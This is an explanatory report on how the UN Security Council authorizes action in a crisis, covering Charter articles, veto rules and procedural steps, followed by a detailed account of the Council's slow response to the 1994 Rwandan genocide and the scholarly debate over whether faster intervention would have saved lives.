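# How fast the UN Security Council acts in a crisis: Rwanda, Syria, Ukraine and a possible AI emergency

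## What is Security Council authorization, and what steps does it take?

The United Nations (UN) Security Council is a group of fifteen states whose decisions bind all 193 UN members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can order sanctions. It can also pass an authorization, which is a resolution that permits named states or a UN mission to take coercive or protective action. Authorization matters because states have otherwise promised, in Article 2(4) of the 1945 UN Charter, not to threaten or use force against one another.

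The Security Council acted late in Rwanda in 1994, and vetoes blocked it on the main question in Syria after 2011 and in Ukraine in 2022. Some people now ask what it could do about an artificial intelligence emergency that lasted only a few weeks. The Council's written rules contain very few obstacles to speed, so most of the delay must have other causes.

### The Charter articles

Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, the UN's members give the Security Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security to ensure "prompt and effective action". Article 25 obliges them to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 28 requires the Council to be able to function continuously, so each Council member keeps a representative at UN headquarters in New York at all times, and meetings can start without waiting for anyone to travel.

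The Council's coercive powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council must first find, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then choose its measures. Article 41 covers measures that don't involve armed force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. Article 42 covers military action by air, sea or land, which the Council can take without trying sanctions first if it considers that they "would be inadequate".

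The Article 39 finding is a political decision rather than a legal test. According to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) by Security Council Report, a New York research organisation independent of the Council, the same tools become available whichever of the three findings the members make. Members have extended "threat to the peace" beyond wars between states to internal conflicts, terrorism, pandemics and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They have been much more reluctant to find "aggression", and had done so only four times by 2019.

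### Nine votes, and no veto

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, procedural proposals, such as whether to put an item on the agenda or whom to invite to speak, need nine of the fifteen votes, and a permanent member's "no" cannot block them. All other proposals need nine votes and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member's power to block these proposals is called the veto, although the Charter does not use the word.

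A permanent member can abstain without vetoing a draft resolution. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but in practice the Council treats a permanent member's abstention or absence as concurrence. A draft with nine votes in favour and six abstentions therefore passes, even if all five permanent members abstain. A draft with fourteen votes in favour fails if the fifteenth is a "no" from a permanent member such as Russia or the United States, and a draft with only eight in favour fails even without a veto.

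The great powers of 1945 made the veto a condition of founding the UN. Security Council Report counted 141 vetoes by the Soviet Union and then Russia through the end of March 2019, 85 by the United States, 32 by the United Kingdom, 18 by France and 14 by China. Britain and France had cast none since December 1989. These figures exclude drafts that sponsors never put to a vote because a permanent member had threatened to veto them. Diplomats call such a threat a "hidden" or "pocket" veto, and it seldom leaves a public record.

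Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council decisions on its peaceful settlement, which is meant to stop states from judging their own cases. The duty does not cover Chapter VII measures, so a permanent member may veto one directed at itself. The rule has also fallen out of use. The last such abstention was in 1960, and the Council did not discuss the clause when Russia vetoed a peaceful-settlement draft on Ukraine in 2014.

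Calling an emergency session of the General Assembly also counts as procedural, so after a veto the Council can still refer a crisis to the Assembly under the 1950 Uniting for Peace procedure.

### From the alert to the arrival

A Security Council response to a crisis takes eight steps: the alert, the request for a meeting, closed consultations, drafting, negotiation, the vote, the search for troops or inspectors, and their arrival.

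Any UN member may alert the Council under Article 35, the route states use most. The General Assembly may also do so, as may the Secretary-General, the head of the UN's staff, under Article 99. These powers are optional and have no deadline, even for a government or official who knows that a disaster is coming.

The request for a meeting goes to the Council's president, a post that rotates monthly among the members in English alphabetical order. The Council has worked since 1946 under rules of procedure that it still calls provisional. Rules 2 and 3, in the UN Security Council's *Chapter I*, oblige the president to call a meeting when a Council member asks for one, or when a matter arrives by one of the routes just described. Neither rule sets a time limit. Rule 1 limits the gap between any two meetings to fourteen days. *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security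 Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) treats this as the deadline for answering a request, which the text of the rule does not support. The limit rarely matters in practice, since the Council's meetings and consultations fill about 55 hours a month.

The president's power to refuse a requested meeting is a little unclear. Security Council Report writes that a president may choose not to call one if members disagree about it. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote the standard manual on the Council's procedure, take a stricter view on its companion website, The Procedure of the UN Security Council. They say the prevailing view in the early decades was that a formal request made the meeting mandatory. When no meeting followed, it was usually because no member would push the point to a vote or because members agreed that meeting would be unwise. Their reading fits the wording of the rules better.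 A president can still be slow to act on a request. In December 2014, under Chad's presidency, the Council took eleven working days to take up a request to discuss human rights in North Korea.

Even after a meeting opens, any member may object to the agenda and force a procedural vote. Russia did so on 31 January 2022, when the United States had asked for a meeting on the Russian troops massing at Ukraine's border, according to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*. A permanent member cannot veto an agenda, but any seven members can block one by voting against it or abstaining. In March 2018, such a vote blocked a briefing on Syria by the UN's human rights chief that seven members wanted to hear. Notice periods are less of a problem. Rule 8 asks for three days' notice of the agenda but waives it in urgent cases, and the usual notice is now one day (Sievers and Daws 2019, *Which of the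 Council's Rules of Procedure have been implicitly modified*).

Members hold most of the real discussion in closed consultations, in a room beside the Council chamber. UN officials may brief them there, states outside the Council may not attend, and nobody keeps a formal record. The Charter does not require this step, but it is where members find out who would vote against what. Any of the fifteen can prolong it by asking for more information or time.

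The member that leads on a given subject, called the "penholder", drafts the resolution. Since about 2010 this has usually been France, the United Kingdom or the United States. The penholder typically agrees a text with the other two, then negotiates with China and Russia, and only afterwards shows it to the elected members, often shortly before the vote. Any member may write its own draft, but Security Council Report found that this had become harder in practice, and in 2018 fifteen elected and incoming members wrote to the president to ask for a fairer share of the work. If the penholder doesn't want a resolution, days can pass before another member drafts one.

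Negotiation is the step with the least predictable length. UN Geneva's *The journey of a UN Security Council resolution* describes it as a loop in which the penholder emails members a "zero draft", collects comments by email, in person or over WhatsApp, revises the text and sends it out again. Some comments come from ministries in the members' capitals, and a disagreement over a single word can delay the draft. In December 2023, members argued over whether a draft on Gaza by the United Arab Emirates should contain the word "ceasefire".

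When the text seems ready, the penholder puts it under a "silence procedure", and it stands if nobody objects within a set period, normally 24 hours. Under the version of the Council's working-methods note that was replaced in December 2024, any member could ask for more time or break the silence. The final text then goes "in blue", a term that comes from the ink once used to print such drafts, and by custom about another day passes before the vote. An agreed text therefore ordinarily takes at least two days, but members can move faster. In April 2018, Russia circulated a draft about a reported chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in the morning, and the Council voted on it that day.

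The vote takes minutes, but the UN has no army, so someone must then find people to send. The Charter's founders foresaw this problem. Under Article 43, states were to sign agreements placing forces at the Council's call, and under Article 45 they were to hold air-force contingents "immediately available" for urgent action. No state ever signed such an agreement, so UN officials or a lead state must ask one government after another for battalions, aircraft or, for an inspection, qualified experts. Each government may refuse, attach conditions or take its time. Getting people there then depends on transport, supplies and a usable airport, and in most missions the host government can cause further delay by withholding visas or landing rights. No rule sets a deadline for finding the people or for getting them there.

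### Statements, demands and authorizations

The Council can produce several kinds of document, and "the Council responded" may refer to any of them.

| Form | Agreement needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | All fifteen members | Political message; not a decision of the Council |
| Presidential statement | All fifteen members | Formal decision, which the president reads out or issues at a public meeting |
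| Resolution that demands | Nine votes, no veto | Can bind the states it addresses, but permits nobody to enforce it |
| Resolution that authorizes | Nine votes, no veto | Permits named states or a UN mission to act, with force if the text allows it |

The weaker forms need wider agreement than a resolution does. A single elected member can block a press statement but not a resolution. Press statements often come quickly after a terrorist attack, when nobody disagrees, but Security Council Report notes that members may need weeks to settle one on a sensitive subject.

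A resolution is binding where the Council "decides" something and a recommendation where it "calls upon" states to act. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court, added in 1971 that the effect depends in each case on the wording, the debates and the Charter articles that the Council invoked. The effect can still be unclear, as with Resolution 2249 of 2015, in which the Council called on states to take "all necessary measures" against the Islamic State group. That phrase usually signals permission to use force, but the Council did not say that it was authorizing anything. The states that bombed the group in Syria cited their right of self-defence instead.

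### What states may do without the Council

That right is in Article 51. If a UN member suffers an armed attack, it may defend itself, and others may help it, until the Council has taken the necessary measures. They must immediately report their actions to the Council, but they need not wait for it to meet or vote. It is less settled whether the right also covers attacks by armed groups rather than states. Governments increasingly claim that it does, and others increasingly accept this, but Security Council Report judged in 2019 that the lawfulness of such claims was not yet clearly established.

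The other main route is consent. A government may invite foreign troops or inspectors onto its territory, and their presence is then not a use of force against it. Under Article 53, regional organisations also need the Council's authorization for enforcement action.

The two exceptions are unlikely to apply when a government kills people inside its own borders, because no state has suffered an armed attack and the government probably won't invite anyone to stop it. In such a case, the Charter offers no lawful basis for outside force except Security Council authorization.

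### Counting the days

Response time is the number of days from the start of a crisis to a specified Council step: a meeting, a statement, a resolution, an authorization or the arrival of forces. Delay means the Council acts late. Paralysis means it cannot act on the central question because a permanent member has cast a veto or the others expect one. The deployment gap is the time between an authorization and the arrival of the people who carry it out.

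| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A militia in a small country begins to kill civilians |
| 3 | A neighbouring state alerts the Council and asks for a meeting |
| 12 | The Council meets, after nine days of argument about the agenda |
| 14 | The penholder circulates a draft authorizing a protection force; a permanent member friendly to the militia threatens a veto |
| 40 | The permanent member drops its objection |
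| 42 | The draft passes with thirteen votes and two abstentions |
| 90 | The first battalion lands |

The response time here is 12 days to a meeting, 42 days to an authorization and 90 days to the arrival of forces. The deployment gap, from authorization to arrival, is 48 days. Paralysis lasts 26 days, from day 14 to day 40.

Delay can reasonably be measured against the fastest course that ordinary practice allows. The Council could have met on day 4 with a draft ready, kept the draft under silence for a day and in blue for another, and voted on day 6. The authorization therefore came 36 days late. The threatened veto accounts for 26 of those days. The other ten, eight spent waiting for the meeting and two writing the draft, were ordinary delays that members could have avoided without anyone changing position. If the permanent member had kept up its threat, there would have been no authorization,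 however quickly everyone else worked.

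## What did the Council do while the genocide in Rwanda was under way?

Day 0 in Rwanda is 6 April 1994. At about 20:30, attackers shot down the plane bringing President Juvénal Habyarimana home to Kigali, the capital. Within an hour the Presidential Guard was setting up roadblocks. Over about a hundred days, soldiers, militias and civilians killed some 800,000 people. Most of the victims were Tutsi, a minority that Hutu extremists had planned to exterminate, and others were moderate Hutu.

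The Council condemned the violence on day 1. On day 15 it voted to withdraw most of the peacekeepers already in Rwanda. It voted for a larger force on day 41 and authorized a French-led operation on day 77, and no permanent member used its veto at any point.

An independent inquiry chaired by Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden, reconstructed these decisions in a report that the United Nations published in December 1999. Its members worked in the UN's archives, which hold staff notes of the Council's closed consultations. The notes are valuable because no formal record exists, but the officials who took them belonged to the staff that the inquiry later criticised.

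### A small mission and an early warning

In August 1993, Rwanda's government signed the Arusha peace agreement with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army that had invaded from Uganda in 1990. Both sides wanted a UN force to help carry it out. Canadian Brigadier-General Roméo Dallaire led a team to Rwanda and estimated that the job needed 4,500 troops. Officials in the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, expected the Council to refuse that many, and the Carlsson inquiry thought they were probably right. The United States had suggested sending 100 people, and France considered 1,000 enough. The Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, asked for 2,548.

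On 5 October 1993 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 872, creating the UN Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR), which Dallaire commanded. Boutros-Ghali had proposed that UNAMIR help recover illegal weapons. The Council left out that task and instead told the mission to contribute to security in Kigali, within a weapons-secure area "established by the parties". The United States had proposed several of the amendments that weakened the text.

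The wording became important on 11 January 1994, 85 days before the plane crash, when Dallaire cabled Major-General Maurice Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser in New York. UNAMIR had found an informant who trained the Interahamwe, a militia attached to the president's party. He said that the militia had trained 1,700 men and that he had orders to register every Tutsi in Kigali, which he suspected was for their extermination. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also said the militia planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the strongest in UNAMIR. He offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons if the UN protected his family. Dallaire admitted that it might be a trap but intended to act within 36 hours.

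Baril shared the cable with Kofi Annan, who then ran the UN's peacekeeping department and later, as Secretary-General, appointed the Carlsson inquiry. In replies sent under Annan's name, his deputy Iqbal Riza told Dallaire not to act, because a raid would exceed the mandate in resolution 872. Dallaire thought the mandate allowed it. UN headquarters instructed him to take the information to President Habyarimana, whose party ran the militia, and to tell the Belgian, French and US ambassadors in Kigali. Habyarimana promised to investigate but never reported back. The head of his party reportedly ordered weapons to be distributed faster.

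Annan and Riza did not brief Boutros-Ghali, and nobody told the Council, although two of its permanent members, France and the United States, knew the gist of the warning. The Carlsson inquiry did not fault the ruling on the mandate, since the Council had deliberately weakened the mandate. It concluded that officials should have taken the problem to the Council by early February at the latest, when UNAMIR reported that the president had done nothing. The Council received only an indirect reference to the raid request, in a report of 31 May, 140 days after the cable.

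In resolution 909 of 5 April, the day before the crash, the Council extended UNAMIR's mission by slightly less than four months, although Boutros-Ghali had asked for six. It told him again to look for savings and made its support conditional on progress in the peace process. Boutros-Ghali had made a similar threat on 1 March, when he warned the president's envoy that UNAMIR could leave within 15 days. A threat to withdraw could only work on people who wanted the UN to stay, and Dallaire's informant had said that the extremists wanted it gone. The Carlsson inquiry thought that the threat might have encouraged them to obstruct the peace agreement.

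### The first fifteen days

On the morning of day 1, members of the Presidential Guard found and shot the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana. Rwandan soldiers disarmed the ten Belgian peacekeepers who had gone to protect her, took them to an army camp and killed them, much as the informant had predicted.

Foreign governments quickly organized evacuations. France sent troops within hours of the crash, and its first three aircraft reached Kigali early on day 2. Six hundred French soldiers were there by day 3, and Belgian paratroopers landed on day 4. Italy and the United States also evacuated people. By the time the last French troops left on day 8, they had brought out up to 1,361 people, including some 450 French nationals and Habyarimana's widow. Distance and transport therefore do not explain why UNAMIR got no reinforcements in the first week.

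On day 3 Riza, again writing for Annan, told Dallaire to help with the evacuation of foreign nationals and allowed him to go beyond his mandate if that was essential to get them out. The permission did not cover Rwandans. In November Dallaire had sent New York draft rules of engagement that would have let UNAMIR use force to stop the killing of civilians, but headquarters never formally replied. On day 5, Belgian UN troops left a technical school in Kigali where about 2,000 people had taken shelter with them. Militiamen and soldiers waiting outside killed many of those left behind.

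Belgium then decided to leave Rwanda. On day 6 its foreign minister, Willy Claes, told Boutros-Ghali of the decision and said he would prefer the whole mission to leave together. His government lobbied Council members to withdraw UNAMIR. The Carlsson inquiry found this campaign "difficult to understand", even given the murder of ten soldiers.

The Council received three documents on day 7. Belgium's ambassador described "widespread massacres" and argued for suspending the mission. The RPF's representative wrote that a crime of genocide had taken place. Nigeria presented a draft resolution to strengthen UNAMIR, on behalf of the Council members in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries.

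Riza gave the Council two choices on day 8, both of which assumed a ceasefire. It could keep UNAMIR without the Belgians for three weeks, or cut it at once to a small political presence. On day 9 the United States said that, if members had to decide then, it would accept only a full withdrawal. Britain and Russia preferred the small presence, and the United States then said it could accept that. Nigeria had already scaled back its position to keeping what was left of the force. The Council's president told the press that day that a ceasefire was the "immediate priority", and did not mention the massacres.

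By day 12 the peacekeeping department saw no ceasefire coming and planned to tell the Council to envisage complete withdrawal. Dallaire objected and asked to keep at least 250 people. The Secretariat changed course on the evening of day 13, and on day 14 Boutros-Ghali sent the Council a report with three options:

- reinforce UNAMIR with several thousand more troops and give it Chapter VII powers to stop the fighting and the massacres;
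- cut it to about 270 people, who would try to arrange a ceasefire;
- withdraw it completely.

Boutros-Ghali wrote in his report that he did not favour withdrawal, but he did not recommend reinforcement there. He left it to his spokesman to tell the press that he supported it. Some Council members were reportedly disappointed that the report made no recommendation. Boutros-Ghali was away from New York for much of this period, and the Carlsson inquiry thought he could have done more to argue for reinforcement.

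On 21 April, day 15 of the genocide, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 912, which cut UNAMIR to about 270 personnel. In the consultations beforehand, Nigeria said that the non-aligned members preferred reinforcement but could not support it because the political will was missing. Britain answered that reinforcement was not feasible, since Somalia had shown how quickly conditions could become dangerous.

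The force was already shrinking when the Council voted to cut it. The Belgians and others had left, reducing it from 2,486 people to 1,705, and Bangladesh, which had supplied the largest contingent, was hinting that it might leave too. So the members who voted for the cut could argue that they were saving part of a mission that might otherwise have collapsed. The inquiry acknowledged that risk but still found the decision "difficult to justify", because the Council had reduced the force instead of doing all it could to build support for stopping the killing.

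### Eighteen days to reverse the decision

On day 23 Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider. He estimated that some 200,000 people had died and wrote that UNAMIR had no power to stop the massacres. He asked members to consider forceful action, either by the UN or by states acting with the Council's permission. The Council voted on day 41. Members can pass an agreed text in about two days, so they spent most of the eighteen days between his request and the vote working out what they could agree to.

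On day 24 the Council put off its answer but issued a statement saying that killings had occurred "especially" in areas under the interim government, which Hutu extremists had formed after the crash. On day 27 Chinmaya Gharekhan, who represented Boutros-Ghali in the Council, reported that no delegation supported enforcement and that all wanted the consent of both Rwandan sides. The United States suggested sending some Council members to the region to gather information, but Britain objected and the idea lapsed.

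Nigeria held the presidency in May, and on day 29 its ambassador warned that the Council might become the laughing stock of the world. He also described a circular problem. Boutros-Ghali was asking African governments for troops, and they wanted to know the size, cost and transport arrangements of the force before they offered any. On day 30 the members asked Boutros-Ghali for contingency plans. At Britain's suggestion they requested these as a "non-paper", an unofficial document, and added that they expected no firm recommendations.

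The non-paper came on day 33 and put the minimum force at 5,500 troops. UNAMIR had asked New York for power to "stop the killings of innocent civilians", but officials changed this in the final version to ensuring "safe conditions" for displaced people, with force allowed only in self-defence. The United States then raised the idea of a protected zone along the border, which might need fewer troops, and Dallaire criticised it. The RPF, which was winning the war, said 5,500 was too many and that it preferred 2,500.

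Members spent most of the last day of consultations on US amendments. The United States wanted an explicit reference to the parties' consent and a delay in the later phases of deployment until the Council made another decision. France and New Zealand objected to starting with only a few observers and one battalion. After some hours, members agreed on a text.

The Council adopted resolution 918 on 17 May, authorizing up to 5,500 troops and imposing an arms embargo. The enlarged force was still a peacekeeping operation under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, so it had no enforcement power under Chapter VII to suppress the killing.

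Few governments then sent anyone. Boutros-Ghali wrote to African heads of state, and some were willing to send soldiers if others paid for and equipped them. On day 45, the RPF captured Kigali airport and refused to hand it over to UNAMIR, which made deployment harder. The Carlsson inquiry's figures show that the new authorization changed little on the ground.

| Date | Day | Authorized strength | Actual strength |
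|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | −15 | about 2,500 | 2,539 |
| 19 April | 13 | about 2,500 | 1,705 |
| 18 June | 73 | 5,500 | 503 |
| 25 July | 110 | 5,500 | 550 |

UNAMIR had a tenth of its authorized troops 69 days after the vote. By then the RPF had defeated the government's army. On day 103 of the genocide, the RPF controlled the whole country except a zone in the south-west that French troops held, and it declared a ceasefire. The rest of the UN force arrived several months later.

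### The French-led operation

On day 74 Boutros-Ghali suggested that the Council consider France's offer to lead a multinational force until UNAMIR was up to strength. France introduced a draft resolution on day 75, and on day 77, 22 June, the Council adopted resolution 929, which authorized the operation under Chapter VII. French and Senegalese forces began Operation Turquoise the same day. By early July, 2,330 French soldiers were taking part.

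The draft took two days because the state that wrote it had already found the troops. The Council had adopted resolution 918 before any soldiers were lined up and left the Secretariat to look for them. The Carlsson inquiry noted that thousands of troops had suddenly become available after the UN had searched for over a month, and regretted that they had not gone to UNAMIR.

Resolution 929 was the most contested of the main decisions on Rwanda. Ten members voted for it, one more than it needed, and Brazil, China, New Zealand, Nigeria and Pakistan abstained. Rwanda was on the Council and did not abstain, so the government directing the genocide must have voted in favour.

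French troops had been in Rwanda from 1990, after the RPF invaded, until late 1993, and the RPF was hostile to their return. Dallaire warned New York that Operation Turquoise could cause trouble for his own mission. He had to evacuate 42 Congolese, Senegalese and Togolese peacekeepers because the RPF objected to their countries' part in the French operation. Two Council-authorized forces were now working in Rwanda, and only the French-led one had enforcement powers.

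### Delay without a veto

The Council was slow to act, but it was not deadlocked. It adopted resolution 912 unanimously, with Nigeria and Rwanda voting in favour. The only opposition to resolution 918 that the inquiry mentions is Rwanda's vote against the arms embargo, which could not block the text. China was the only permanent member that did not support resolution 929, and it abstained.

A hidden veto is harder to rule out. The closest thing to one in the Secretariat's notes came on day 9, when the US would accept only withdrawal, but it softened that position in the same round of talks. Reinforcement also lacked support among members without a veto. Brazil, for example, resisted strong "interventionist" language in early May, as did Britain and China. If Gharekhan's account of day 27 is right, a draft for an enforcement mission would have fallen short of nine votes even without a veto.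 The Council was free to act throughout, but it moved in the wrong direction for the first fifteen days.

Poor information was part of the reason. On day 2 Dallaire and Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, the Secretary-General's representative in Kigali, reported to New York a "very well planned, organized, deliberate" campaign of terror that included the massacre of Tutsi. On day 3 Riza briefed the Council on widespread fighting and disorder. Gharekhan usually spoke for the whole Secretariat in the consultations, and the officials who followed Rwanda day to day were normally absent. Several elected members told the inquiry that they had learned the nature of the killings from non-governmental organisations.

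But the Council had been told enough by day 7, when Belgium and the RPF wrote to it. The Carlsson inquiry describes the killings as "known to all" by the time the Council adopted resolution 912 on day 15. Better briefings might have changed what members did in January and February, but probably not how they voted on that resolution.

Members' response to the information depended on how they understood the crisis. UNAMIR had come to supervise a peace agreement between two armies, and when the violence began, its leaders, the Secretariat and the Council all tried to restore the ceasefire. They had some reason to, since the RPF had resumed the war by day 2. But the massacres were a separate campaign against civilians, and a truce between the armies would not necessarily have ended them. The mistake also made withdrawing UNAMIR seem logical, since there was no ceasefire for it to support. Nigeria's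 ambassador complained on day 22 that members were giving too much attention to the ceasefire talks and too little to the massacres. The inquiry called the approach a "costly error of judgment".

The deaths of Pakistani and US soldiers during a UN intervention in Somalia in 1993 made members even more cautious. Just as the Council was preparing to strengthen UNAMIR, a UN commission on those deaths advised the UN to refrain from further peace enforcement inside states. The UN already had about 70,000 peacekeepers in the field, and member states owed it more than $1 billion for peacekeeping.

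In reaction to Somalia, the United States adopted Presidential Decision Directive 25 (PDD-25), which set strict conditions on US support for UN peacekeeping. The main text of the Carlsson inquiry's report implies that the directive was in force when the genocide began, but the report's chronology dates President Clinton's signature to 3 May, day 27. That is after resolution 912, so the directive itself cannot explain that resolution. The attitude behind it was older, as the US amendments to resolution 872 show. PDD-25 could have influenced the negotiations on resolution 918, in which the United States asked for consent, available resources and a refined plan before the later deployments.

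Several governments also avoided the word genocide. The 1948 Genocide Convention commits states to prevent and punish the crime, so using the word would have made inaction harder to defend. The Council's statement on day 24 nearly quoted the Convention's definition but left out the term. Boutros-Ghali used it on US television on day 28 and in a report to the Council on day 55. Some members wanted the word in the resolution on the enlarged force, and others refused. Resolution 925 of 8 June, which endorsed the deployment plan, used "acts of genocide" because China would not accept "genocide" alone.

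The word "genocide" was probably not a legal obstacle. The Council needed only to find a threat to the peace to use Chapter VII, and it authorized the French-led operation without having agreed to use the term unqualified. The inquiry's explanation, that states avoided the term because they did not want to act, seems right.

Rwanda had joined the Council as an elected member in January 1994. Its ambassador represented the government whose forces were doing much of the killing, and he had full access to the Council's discussions. Secretariat officials and Council members told the Carlsson inquiry that his presence limited what the Secretariat felt able to tell the Council and how freely members talked.

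Other elected members pushed for more, with limited results. Nigeria drafted the first proposal for a stronger force and kept raising the massacres, but it scaled back its demands within two days and on day 15 voted for resolution 912, which cut UNAMIR. Seven abstentions would have blocked the resolution, but UNAMIR would then have had its old mandate without its best troops, so this would not have helped much unless somebody offered soldiers. New Zealand's main recorded contribution was to resist the slower US timetable for resolution 918. Neither country had the aircraft and troops that France could send within hours.

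### The inquiry's conclusions and the Council's reply

The Carlsson inquiry blamed a lack of resources and political will, and said the Secretary-General, the Secretariat, the Council, UNAMIR and the UN's members shared responsibility. It concluded that even a force of 2,500 should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres. It made fourteen recommendations, including an action plan to prevent genocide, a better flow of information to the Council, and a study of whether members could suspend a state in Rwanda's position from the Council. Annan accepted the conclusions in full.

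The Council discussed the report on 14 April 2000, almost four months after its publication (UN Security Council, *4127th Meeting*, 2000). No speaker defended resolution 912. Richard Holbrooke, for the United States, repeated Clinton's admission that the world "did not act quickly enough after the killing began". Jeremy Greenstock, for Britain, said that officials had probably been justified in thinking the Council lacked the "political stomach" for the truth. Neither mentioned what his own government had argued in April 1994. France defended Operation Turquoise and asked whether it should have stood by again. China's ambassador spoke of "massive killings" and a "tragedy" but still did not use the word genocide.

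The Netherlands gave the most searching answer. Its ambassador, Peter van Walsum, said that whether an action is feasible depends on when it happens, and that the will to intervene usually shrinks as the need grows. He said that if the Secretariat had been concerned about secrecy in January 1994, it might have been safer to tell the fourteen ambassadors on the Council other than Rwanda's than to tell President Habyarimana. He also raised a problem he could not solve. A democracy that loses soldiers comes under pressure to bring the rest home, and the more predictable this is, the more reason a mission's enemies have to attack that country's contingent. He doubted that anyone could define when the Council should suspend a member, and he did not think Rwanda's seat was the only reason the Council was reluctant to condemn the interim government.

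Other members questioned how much the inquiry could change. Malaysia's ambassador thought it had relied too heavily on the RPF's account and wanted a wider investigation. He added that better communication within the UN would not be enough if its leading members withheld resources. Russia warned against leading civilians to expect protection that peacekeepers could not provide. Namibia's ambassador said some practices that had contributed to inaction in Rwanda persisted as the UN considered other conflicts, and that governments still thought first about troop numbers and cost.

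## Would faster authorization have saved lives in Rwanda?

A faster vote would probably have saved tens of thousands of people in Rwanda, and perhaps more than a hundred thousand if soldiers had followed within about ten days. Researchers' estimates differ because they disagree about how fast the killers worked, when foreign governments knew what was happening, and whether a few thousand soldiers could have frightened the killers into stopping. The debate began when General Dallaire said that with enough troops and the right mandate he could have prevented most of the killing.

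### The case for 5,000 troops

In January 1997 ten generals, including Dallaire, met at Georgetown University to assess his claim. The US Army and the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, a US research body, sponsored the meeting. In its report, *Preventing Genocide*, US Army colonel Scott Feil (1998) concluded that a modern force of 5,000, mostly from one country, could have "significantly altered the outcome" if it had gone to Rwanda between 7 and 21 April, the first 15 days of the genocide. He thought it could have contained the violence around Kigali, kept it out of the countryside and helped to end the civil war. The generals broadly agreed that any action after the last week of April would have needed far more force.

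Dallaire's plan used five battalions with Chapter VII powers. Two would fly into Kigali and secure it while specialists silenced the extremist radio stations, and a third would drive down the east of the country from Uganda. The last two would then push into the north-west and west. Some of the other generals thought this gave the killers and both armies too much time to react. They wanted all 5,000 troops to arrive at once and stop all violence, including the RPF's advance. They argued that soldiers could not have told genocidal killing from ordinary war, and that a force that stopped only the genocide would have looked like the RPF's ally.

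Both plans rested on several assumptions:

- **Resistance would be light.** Dallaire considered full opposition from either army "very remote" and expected small units to block roads. Neither army had fought the evacuation troops in April or the French in June.
- **The killers would respond to pressure.** One panel member who had been in Rwanda said the genocide began in earnest only when the extremists sensed that nobody would intervene.
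- **The United States would take part.** Feil counted 90 to 100 flights by large transport aircraft. His model, a brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division, could set itself up within 24 hours at a distance of about 450 miles. That covers the hop from a base in Uganda, but not the journey from the United States.
- **The countryside was still largely quiet.** Otherwise, securing Kigali first would not have prevented the massacres elsewhere.

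Feil gave no estimate of lives saved. He conceded in a note that the effect of early intervention is hard to demonstrate, since success produces a "nonevent".

### Kuperman's reply

The American political scientist Alan Kuperman rejected the assumptions about transport and the countryside in a magazine article in early 2000 and then in his book *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001). He argued in the book that even if Western leaders had ordered troops in as soon as they knew of a nationwide genocide, the troops could have saved at most a quarter of the 500,000 Tutsi who died. He calculated that death toll by subtracting about 150,000 survivors from a Tutsi population of about 650,000. Higher totals, such as the 800,000 in the Carlsson inquiry's report, include Hutu victims or start from a larger Tutsi population.

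In Kuperman's account, the killing began almost everywhere on day 1, but mobs with machetes and clubs killed relatively few people at first. Most Tutsi fled to churches, schools and stadiums, where they could hold off attackers by throwing stones. From about day 7, soldiers and police arrived with grenades and guns, and the mobs then killed the survivors. By day 15 the attackers had destroyed most of these refuges, and perhaps 250,000 Tutsi were dead.

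Kuperman also argued that President Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide until about 20 April, day 14. Journalists were describing a civil war that the Tutsi rebels were winning, and some reported that the violence was dying down. Most reports came from Kigali, where about four per cent of Rwandans lived. On day 12 the *New York Times* still gave a toll of 20,000, about a tenth of Kuperman's estimate for that date.

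Kuperman worked out what three kinds of intervention could have achieved after an order on 20 April. The largest force he considered weighed 26,550 tons, including 200 helicopters. At an optimistic 800 tons a day, aircraft would have needed 33 days to move it, and the whole force would have been in place about 40 days after the order. Paratroopers could have seized Kigali airport on the fourth day, and the capital could have been under control within two weeks, but large numbers of soldiers would have reached the countryside only later.

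| Intervention | Large-scale killing stops | Tutsi saved | Share of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 15,000 troops, whole country | Days 39 to 49 | 125,000 | 25% |
| 6,000 troops, south and west only | By day 35 | 100,000 | 20% |
| Air power alone | No date given | 75,000 | 15% |

The 6,000 troops would have saved almost as many people as the 15,000 because they could have turned to the massacres sooner by staying out of the war between the two armies. The figure for air power is much less certain because it rests only on an assumption that air power would have halved the killing after late April.

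He thought Feil's 5,000 troops were too few as well as too late. Only about 1,000 could have policed Kigali, or three for every thousand residents. He also doubted that news of their coming would have deterred anyone, because the killers were already guilty and might have hurried to kill the remaining witnesses, as militias did when the RPF approached.

### Des Forges's answer

Alison Des Forges, a historian who investigated the genocide for Human Rights Watch, disputed his dates and his focus on American troops. In *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda* (2000), she wrote that US officials knew within two days that extremists with a genocidal agenda were claiming control of the government. She said a State Department briefing on 8 April made clear that they knew Hutu soldiers were killing Tutsi and that the violence went beyond the capital. Three months earlier, a CIA study had predicted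 half a million deaths if violence resumed.

Des Forges argued that soldiers already in Rwanda could have deterred the killers. UNAMIR had more than 2,000 people there, about 1,000 French and Belgian troops flew in for the evacuation, and 250 US Marines waited across the border. Belgian military records described cases in which peacekeepers stopped killings when they were allowed to use their weapons. The organizers of the genocide twice called off attacks on hundreds of Tutsi at a Kigali hotel after foreign governments telephoned to protest. She thought people who had hesitated joined in because foreign indifference convinced them that the genocide would succeed. She also wrote that Kuperman exaggerated the early speed and extent of the killing.

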